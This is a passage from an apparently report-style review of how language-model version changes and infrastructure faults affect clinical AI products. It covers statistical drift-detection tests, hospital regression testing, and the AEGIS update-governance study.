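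*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends locking the model version, running every case several times, comparing models on the same cases and keeping the settings fixed. None of the studies that used the chat website could lock the version.

### Pooling studies of "GPT-4"

Version changes also complicate reviews that pool studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target* (October 2026), Zhang criticized a review of language models in mental health care that had pooled four studies under "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5". OpenAI released three GPT-4 snapshots in 2023 alone, followed by several versions of GPT-4o. In Zhang's view, the pooled GPT-4 figure "corresponds to no single system a clinician could deploy." Zhang asked the reviewers to report each study's version and test date, and to check whether excluding studies with no stated version changed the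 result.

*Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) says that the review's appendix already listed model versions and dates wherever the original studies gave them. The reviewers accept that the pooled figure is an average over several related models. They agree that the higher sensitivity the review found for GPT-4 is not evidence that it was better than GPT-3.5, since nobody had tested the difference. Results varied widely between studies, but so did prompts, patients and tasks, so the reviewers can't say how much of the variation came from model versions.

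The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. An average can describe how well a family of models has done across different settings, but a hospital can't use it as the expected accuracy of the version it runs. Zhang's main example, the fall from 84% to 51% on prime numbers, is weak evidence that GPT-4's versions differed much in mental health screening. When a study doesn't name its version, the publication date at least rules out versions released later. For example, a paper published in September 2023 can't have used the snapshot OpenAI released that November.

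### Repeat tests on newer models

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Researchers have begun to repeat clinical tests on newer models.

Elmaağaç, Özercan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models*, put 88 questions to three free chat products in May 2025 and May 2026. Two urologists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the product or the year. ChatGPT's median rating rose from 4 to 5 and DeepSeek's from 3 to 5, while Perplexity's fell from 5 to 4. The urologists had potential safety concerns about seven of DeepSeek's answers in 2025 and none in 2026. ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to version 5.5 and DeepSeek from R1 to V4, both openly named new models.

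*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter test that kept the model names constant. The researchers showed 300 X-rays, half of them with fractures, to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and again a month later.

| | Accuracy in December | Accuracy in January | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
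|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0% | 77.8% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7% | 73.6% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 54.9% | 13 | 19 |

The accuracy figures don't match the counts. ChatGPT's 5.2-point drop in accuracy would be about 16 X-rays, but the counts show a net loss of four, or 1.3 points. The figures for the other two products don't match either. Aydogan and colleagues found no significant change in any product, but they based those tests on the counts. If the accuracy figures are correct instead, some of the changes could be significant.

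None of these newer clinical tests used a dated API snapshot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used one in an experiment outside medicine, where GPT-4o graded the work of AI agents. The researchers ran the experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, each time with the snapshot dated August 6, 2024. A measure of the grader's influence on the agents averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that the procedure and snapshot name were the same in both months and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model silently. It may have, but eight exact zeros could also mean that the experiment's software had stopped reading GPT-4o's replies correctly.

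## Statistical tests for a changed language model behind an API

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing systems made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks, though the models' names stayed the same. In the worst hour, on August 31, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A vendor with a product built on Claude could have passed worse answers to hospitals even though neither company had released a new version.

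Anthropic described the causes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The tokens in the table are the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.

| Fault | What went wrong | Claude models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests went to servers set up for a coming feature, the ability to read much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
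| Corrupted text | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in computer code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, probably also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers made the fault far more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others got none. The fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and at less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

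The token-selection fault came from rounding. Some parts of the software stored probabilities less precisely than others, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token could be dropped. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Engineers removed the workaround in August, thinking they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic's repair may also have slightly changed some users' outputs.

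Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's routing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the faults. In the September 9 entry, Anthropic wrote that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected since August 5, so customers read this five weeks after the fault began. Anthropic gave the 16% figure in its postmortem eight days later.

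Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users made similar complaints in April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton explained that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 faults were in the software and settings around the model file, so a vendor would not have avoided them by pinning a version, which means asking to keep one model version instead of following the newest.

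### Incidents in 2026

Similar problems have occurred since. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and told users so in the product. It reversed the decision after about a month.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
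- A new standing instruction told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

None of these changes affected the API, so a vendor that tested only the API would have found nothing wrong. A note-writing product could get worse in the same way if its vendor changed the prompts or how the product handles earlier text.

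In August 2026, OpenAI mistakenly sent about 3% of certain ChatGPT requests to a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini. The figure comes from a user's account of OpenAI's acknowledgment, in the forum thread *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*. Users had noticed the swap in the technical data returned with each answer. One record in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* lists a GPT-5.6 model as the one requested and GPT-5.5-mini as the one that replied. Some swaps may have been deliberate, since a reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), apparently from OpenAI staff, says the company may limit access to some models because of account activity.

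These swaps happened in the ChatGPT app, but a vendor that uses an API could run the same check by saving any model name returned with an answer. The check fails when one name covers two versions. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but the July version in OpenAI's programming tool (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

OpenAI's API has had faults too. On August 14, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned malformed or unexpected content for about 11 hours, according to a copy of the company's notice in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). A notice from October 27, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), also covers the API, but "degraded performance" may mean slow or failed requests rather than worse answers.

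### Comparing two batches of answers

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, a tester has to compare batches of them. Let P be the distribution of a model's answers to a set of prompts at one date, and Q the distribution at a later date. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

P = Q

As with McNemar's test, the tester rejects this hypothesis if the p-value falls below a limit chosen in advance.

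Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) call this problem model equality testing. They define two APIs as equal only if they have the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. A significant difference shows that the API changed, but nobody can test every prompt, so a result of "no difference" covers only the prompts in the test.

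Gao and colleagues' method compares answers token by token. Suppose a tester collects several 50-token answers to one prompt in March and several more in June. Any two March answers have the same token in the same position at 30 of the 50 positions on average, and so do any two June answers. But a March answer and a June answer match at only 26. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, adds the two averages within the batches and subtracts twice the average between them:

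30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8

If the model had not changed, March and June answers would match about as often as answers from the same month do, and the result would be close to zero.

This method works with any API that returns text, and the tester does not need to know the correct answers. However, random word choice can hide a small change. If a model's probability of choosing a certain word rises from 50% to 52%, a tester who sees only the chosen words needs thousands of answers to detect the change.

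### Log-probability tracking

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A probability of 50% has a log-probability of −0.69, and 10% has −2.30. With these numbers, a tester can look directly for a rise in a token's probability from 50% to 52%.

The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests can affect the rounding. Successive requests may also run on different chips. A tester who treated every difference as a change would get constant false alarms, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages:

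1. Send the endpoint a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for a single token. Save the log-probabilities that come back, and repeat until there is a batch of, say, ten replies.
2. Collect a second batch in the same way at a later date.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each batch. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply, because the missing token can't have scored higher.
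4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.

Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first batch and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.2 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2.

A permutation test then shows whether 0.2 is unusual. The tester mixes the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates S again. If the model had not changed, grouping the replies by date would be as arbitrary as grouping them at random. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.012.

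Most changes to a model, such as more training or storing the weights at lower precision, alter nearly all its weights and therefore tend to shift its response to any prompt. This is why even the prompt "x" could reveal a change in how the model summarizes a visit.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five open models, whose weights anyone can download. They made 58 altered copies of each, 290 in all, by training the model a little more, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. In this experiment, AUROC is the probability that comparing an altered copy with its original gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself.

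| Test | AUROC (95% interval) | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so the lead in accuracy may be small. The difference in cost is very large. However, the $0.14 covers only one request an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so collecting a batch of ten replies would take ten hours. Each method used ten answers per prompt. Model equality testing would do better with more answers, but would cost more.

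Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to small alterations. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of about 6% and model equality testing required half. All three tests had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that takes less compute than ordinary fine-tuning and changes a model far less. The largest of the five models had 8 billion weights, which is small for a commercial product.

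### Hourly checks of 189 live endpoints

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
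| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was at least 1 and far above its usual level at that endpoint. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The count of zero for OpenAI therefore doesn't rule out smaller changes.

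The rates for single providers are also uncertain. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had two changes in 1.6 endpoint-years of monitoring. If changes occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could be between one every seven years or so and four or five a year. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues don't list which of the changed endpoints were pinned. One of the Azure changes affected an endpoint named "gpt-4o", with no date. OpenAI's own snapshot of that model dated August 6, 2024, showed no change between June and December 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* reports a suspected change in the same snapshot between May and June 2026. Log-probabilities saved in those two months would have been much better evidence than eight scores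 of zero.

At other companies, endpoints changed even when the model's name included a date. Fireworks' endpoint for deepseek-chat-v3-0324 changed three times, and Crusoe's for deepseek-r1-0528 changed once. The numbers at the end are release dates, so each name refers to one published set of weights. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models like these. The hosting company might have stored the weights at lower precision, changed its software or moved to other chips.

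The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Chauvin and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, and found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models also stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens through OpenRouter, which made the cheapest version of the test impossible there.

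Several of the same researchers have since developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a test that needs only the text of the answer (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest probability.

The method uses a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses. A model gives each token a score, z. If only two tokens, A and B, have a realistic chance, then at temperature T the probability of A is

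1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B) ÷ T))

When the scores are equal, the probability of A is 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

On an ordinary prompt, where token A's score might be two points above B's, a model at a very low temperature picks A almost every time, and it still does after a small change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on a prompt with one leading token, while almost any change becomes easy to detect on a prompt with a tie.

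Exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur, are fairly common in practice because computers round the scores and the scores vary slightly between requests. To find ties, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer as border inputs. They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, including some that had to produce a little reasoning before answering. A border input for one model rarely works for another, so the search has to be repeated when a vendor deliberately changes models.

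### Ten identical answers

Suppose a vendor has a border input to which its model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A week later, the vendor sends the prompt ten more times and gets ten identical answers. If the model had not changed, the probability of ten "yes" answers would be (1/2)¹⁰, and the same for ten "no" answers:

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.002

An unchanged model would rarely give this result, so the vendor has good evidence of a change. The calculation assumes an even split beforehand. If the split had been 70 to 30, ten identical answers would have a probability of 0.028, more than ten times as high. The vendor therefore needs a good estimate of the original split. Chauvin and colleagues collect 50 answers per prompt to estimate it.

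False alarms also accumulate when the test is repeated. A vendor that ran it every hour on one prompt would get about 17 a year (8,760 ÷ 512) from a model that never changed. A stricter limit or more prompts would reduce that number. The probability of three identical answers to one prompt is 25%, but the probability that five prompts each get three identical answers, which takes only 15 requests to test, is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

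B3IT collects three answers to each of five prompts. For each prompt, it measures how far the share of each answer has moved from its original value, then averages the results across prompts. A move from an even split to a single answer counts as 0.5. In tests on altered copies of nine open models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90, and running the full test every hour cost $2.20 a year. At a similar cost, model equality testing reached 0.61, even after the researchers adapted it to use a temperature of zero.

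Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. On January 29, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A vendor that requested the older model by its full name and missed the announcement would have received answers from the new one.

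A change counted as lasting only if the average distance stayed above 0.5 for at least four days, after at least four days below 0.5. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it would miss an 11-hour fault like the one in GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Changes the tests can miss

Both methods work best when a change affects every request, but Anthropic's routing fault affected only some. While it affected 0.8% of requests, a vendor sending one test request an hour would have had an 82% chance of not reaching a wrong server all day. Even at 16%, only about four of the day's 24 requests would have reached one, and the average log-probability would have moved by about a sixth as much as if every request had.

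Log-probability tracking might have missed the token-selection fault. The fault arose when the software selected a token, so the probabilities calculated before that step could have looked normal. B3IT would have had a better chance of detecting the fault because it uses the selected token.

Some models reason at length before they answer, and an API may hide the reasoning. B3IT failed at two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because hidden reasoning kept the researchers from seeing the first token. A change that affects only long texts might also not alter the reply to a single letter. A company could even recognize the test prompts and keep its replies to them constant, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation would be worse if anyone found out.

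Many of the changes the tests detect may be harmless. At one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. A new chip could shift the log-probabilities without changing any diagnosis in a visit note. Neither test measures clinical accuracy, but a vendor can treat an alarm as a signal to rerun its reference set.

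### Who could run the tests

The company that makes or hosts the model has the best access, because it can compare its live servers with a reference copy and look up what changed on the day of an alarm. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. Customers would still have to rely on the company to publish the results.

A clinical vendor can test the endpoint its product uses from its own account, and should do so even if outside researchers already monitor the same model, because a fault can affect one service much more than another. The peak rate of the 2025 routing fault was about 90 times as high on Anthropic's most affected service as on Bedrock. The vendor also knows when it changed its own prompts, so it can separate those changes from its supplier's. Hourly checks cost very little. The larger expense is staff time to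 investigate alarms and rerun clinical cases.

The vendor could then send its hospitals a short report with the date of the change, the endpoint, the test result and the results on the clinical cases. Without the clinical results, a hospital could not tell whether a change detected with a p-value of 0.002 mattered to its patients. Rules and contracts determine whether the vendor has to send such a report.

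A hospital that builds its own tool can run the tests itself. Singapore General Hospital and Included Health built their own tools, so they can run the tests if their suppliers' endpoints allow the necessary requests.

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't query the model inside it. With a note-writing product, it can't send the letter "x", set the temperature or see a log-probability, but it can compare the notes. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features of a model's writing, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, and tested whether the distributions of those features differed between two batches of text. They found that they could distinguish language models using simple features. They compared separate models, including several generations from OpenAI, so a small update might be harder to detect.

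A hospital could apply the idea by playing the same stored recordings through the product each month. For each feature of the resulting notes, such as word count, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Dima and colleagues use finds the largest gap between two months' cumulative distributions. If 30% of March notes and 55% of June notes had fewer than 200 words, the gap at 200 words would be 25 percentage points. With 142 notes in each batch, the number of consultations that Fox and colleagues used, a largest gap of about 16 points would be significant at the 5% level.

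Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm, as it did with the control charts for chest X-rays. A hospital that tests ten features can keep the overall risk at about 5% by testing each one at the 0.5% significance level.

This test covers the whole product, including the vendor's prompts and filters, so it could detect a change like the shortened messages in Claude Code. It can't show which company made the change. The hospital would have to ask the vendor, which could answer better if it had been testing its own endpoint.

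## Regression tests before an update goes live

A vendor that monitors its API endpoint may learn that the model behind it has changed. To find out whether the change affects patients, someone has to run clinical cases through both versions, preferably before the new one reaches a clinic. Rerunning a reference set after a change to find what got worse is called regression testing.

### One update, step by step

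Suppose a vendor wants to move its note-writing product to a newer foundation model, and a hospital can try the new version first.

1. The hospital takes a frozen reference set of 400 recorded consultations. Clinicians have already listed the facts each note must contain, and nobody changes the cases or the lists between versions.
2. Both versions write a note for every consultation.
3. Clinicians check the notes without knowing which version wrote them.
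4. The hospital counts each kind of error separately and compares the counts with limits it set beforehand.
5. If the new version passes, it runs in shadow for two weeks, and reviewers look at visits where the two versions disagree about a drug, dose or allergy.
6. The hospital accepts the update, asks clinicians to review it, or rejects it. It keeps the old version available so that it can roll back, meaning return to that version.

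Step 4 might give these invented results:

| Error | Cases where it could occur | New errors | Errors fixed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy left out | 40 | 2 | 1 | No new errors |
| Wrong dose | 120 | 1 | 6 | 2 new errors |
| Follow-up instruction left out | 200 | 4 | 15 | 6 new errors |
| Repetition or awkward wording | 400 | 20 | 61 | Fewer new than fixed |

The new version fixes 83 errors and makes 27 new ones, so its average score is better. It still goes to clinical review because of the two missing allergies. Average scores also hid lost cases in the Norwegian mammography study.

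The right test categories depend on the product. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the failures of language-model features into six groups, each with its own tests: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. Zhou developed the scheme on a single product, an assistant that answers staff questions in clinical research software.

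A hospital doesn't need the same evidence for every update. Abou Mrad and colleagues think a blinded comparison and a monitored release may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. For a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse, they want a trial in the clinic's normal workflow. They also advise deciding in advance which results would trigger a rollback.

### Eleven rounds of AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these decisions. It was designed for manufacturers that retrain their models on new patients, partly to support the change plans that the FDA authorizes. The team tried it on a sepsis model with public intensive-care data, using a fifth of one hospital's patients (4,067 people) as the frozen reference set.

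In each round, AEGIS retrains the model, tests it on the reference set and applies these rules in order:

- Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65. Other measures have minimums too.
- Send it to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723.
- Give conditional approval, which means release with extra monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70. This score is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has shifted significantly.
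- Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if the drift score exceeds 0.90 or if that version performs poorly on the newest patients.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first model) | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0 | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | More patients from the same hospital | 74.2% to 75.3% | 92.6% to 93.3% | 0 | Approve each time |
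| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Ordinary patients, but a contaminated training set | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

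Round 10 shows why a minimum sensitivity is useful. The rejected model missed 57% of septic patients, but its AUROC was 0.912, almost the same as the first model's 0.922. A manufacturer that checked only AUROC would have released it.

In round 9, AEGIS approved a new version of the model without review, even though it wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the first model. The rules allowed this because they compared only sensitivity with the first model. In a hospital, nurses would have received about twice as many false alarms.

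The decision in round 8 is also questionable, because AEGIS approved the model even though sensitivity was lower than in round 7, which went to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the full system defers the comparison with the first model in this round, and that the model would have gone to review without this exception. They argue that signs of problems in the version in use make a replacement more urgent. That is reasonable if the replacement is better, but a clinician should probably confirm that it is.

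AEGIS governed a demonstration model that no hospital used. The model drew on data from each patient's whole intensive-care stay, including any time after sepsis began, so it wasn't making real predictions. The researchers also designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions. The results show that the software mostly follows its rules, but they don't measure how often it would catch an unplanned failure. The 0.65 minimum came from the published sensitivity of standard early-warning scores, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own figure.

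One part of the study did use an unplanned difference, that between patients at the two hospitals. With batches of 200 patients from the second hospital, the drift score reached 0.30 only 11% of the time. With batches of 500, it always reached 0.30 but never 0.90. Like image monitoring, the score measures only the inputs, so it would miss a change to the model itself.

### Language-model upgrades outside medicine

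Researchers have compared successive language models in more detail outside medicine than in it. None of the four studies in this part used clinical cases, so their error rates don't apply to hospital products, but those products could fail in the same ways.

An upgrade can break the format of an answer, as an update to GPT-4 did in 2023. In *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026), Chishti, Oyinloye and Li reported a small manual test of seven Claude models. They typed 25 programming prompts into the Claude website, three to five times each. Database and login functions were fairly stable from one model to the next, but tasks that required a fixed data format were less so. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data.

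One function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so random variation is a plausible explanation.

An upgrade can also change many correct answers. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query. They kept each prompt fixed, changed the model and compared its grades with people's. The simple prompt asked for a grade directly, while the rubric prompt broke the grading into a series of questions. The table gives accuracy for two collections of searches, from 2019 and 2020.

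| Update | Prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Simple | 56%, 60% | 36%, 39% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Rubric | 39%, 50% | 45%, 51% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Simple | 47%, 59% | 54%, 62% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Simple | 45%, 52% | 47%, 51% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the old model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of passages correctly. Losing 28% of those correct grades would lower accuracy by only about 16 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

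With the rubric prompt, the same upgrade raised average accuracy. A vendor therefore has to test a new model with its own prompts, since another company's good results may depend on different ones. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* by Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), an older study of GPT-3.5 models, found that more than half of the updates helped some prompts for spotting abusive comments and hurt others.

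Negative flips can also cluster in one type of case. In one of Ma and colleagues' two datasets, 90% of the negative flips involved abusive discussions, which made up only 43% of all discussions. Ma and colleagues recommend setting limits for groups of similar cases, because individual answers change too often for each change to block an update, and an overall average is too coarse.

If someone could predict which answers an update would flip, clinicians could check only those. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, using six pairs of successive versions of small open models. Some of the signals they tested measured how confident one model was, and others measured how far the two versions' probabilities differed.

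No signal worked best on every test. On one large multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence separated flips from unchanged answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. Nobody knows which questions those are in live use, and without that information the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on programming and harder mathematics. Combining signals rarely improved the results.

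Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other examples, it caught a similar or larger share but brought no clear net gain, because the old model wrongly answered some questions that the new one had answered correctly. Many of the signals require access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell models through an API don't provide.

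Confidence alone does not reliably identify negative flips. Ma and colleagues found that 64% of them involved questions on which the model gave the same answer in all 20 runs.

### How many cases are enough

A clean result on a small reference set is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a hospital runs 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no new errors. If the true rate of new errors is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution to

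(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1%. For small rates, the answer is always close to 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no new errors | Rate of new errors that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital with 100,000 visits a year could find no new errors in 300 test cases and still get 1,000 notes a year with a new error. If it found one new error, the plausible rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

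The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of the visits the product will process. Ten runs of the same case count as one case.

Even a large reference set can contain few patients with the condition a model is meant to detect. If 8% of the 4,067 patients in the AEGIS reference set had sepsis, there would be 325 sepsis cases, and the allowed 0.015 drop in sensitivity would mean missing about five more of them. When Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reference set, the decision in round 7 came out the same in only 59% of the resamples.

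A regression test is more likely to catch rare, dangerous errors if it includes cases chosen to provoke them. Suppose patients mention a drug allergy in 2% of visits, and a new version leaves it out of the note in 10% of those. The error affects one note in 500. A test on 300 random visits would include about six with an allergy and would have a 55% chance of missing the error. If the hospital instead picked 30 visits in which the patient mentioned an allergy, that chance would fall to 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The hospital would need nearly 1,600 random visits to do as well.

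The hospital should report results for the targeted and random cases separately. Ten percent is the error rate among patients with allergies, and mixing those 30 cases with the random ones would give a rate that describes no real group of patients. The hospital also needs the random cases because people can only target dangers they have thought of. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their prompts, which they wrote to match failures they expected.

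### Variable wording

A regression test can check a note's facts and constraints, such as whether it names the allergy, gives the right dose and fits the record's format. Requiring identical text wouldn't work, because two good notes about the same visit can use different words.

A test also has to run each case several times. If a product leaves out a fact in 20% of its attempts at a case, there is an 80% chance that a single run won't show the omission. The chance of seeing it at least once is 67% with five runs and 89% with ten.

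This variation makes a limit of zero errors hard to use. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, all structured answers must have the correct format. A product that gets the format right 99.5% of the time would fail such a test on 300 answers about 78% of the time, even if nothing had changed. For minor errors, a hospital could require that the new version be worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. For a missing allergy, it may prefer to keep the limit of zero, accept the false alarms and have a clinician look at each failure.

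### Reference sets that age or leak

A reference set has to stay the same so that versions are comparable, but patients and practice change. This problem arose in a second AEGIS experiment, which used software that outlines brain tumors on scans. Some patients were scanned before surgery and others after treatment. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. From round 7 to round 11, the score on each new batch of scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while the score on the frozen reference set fell from 0.74 to 0.71. AEGIS rejected every version from round 8 onward.

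The software may have been getting worse for patients the hospital still treated, or the frozen set may no longer have resembled the patients it would be used on. The rule can't distinguish between these explanations. A hospital could add a second frozen set of recent cases, keep the old one for continuity and report both scores. If a version improved on one set and declined on the other, clinicians could decide which group of patients the product should serve.

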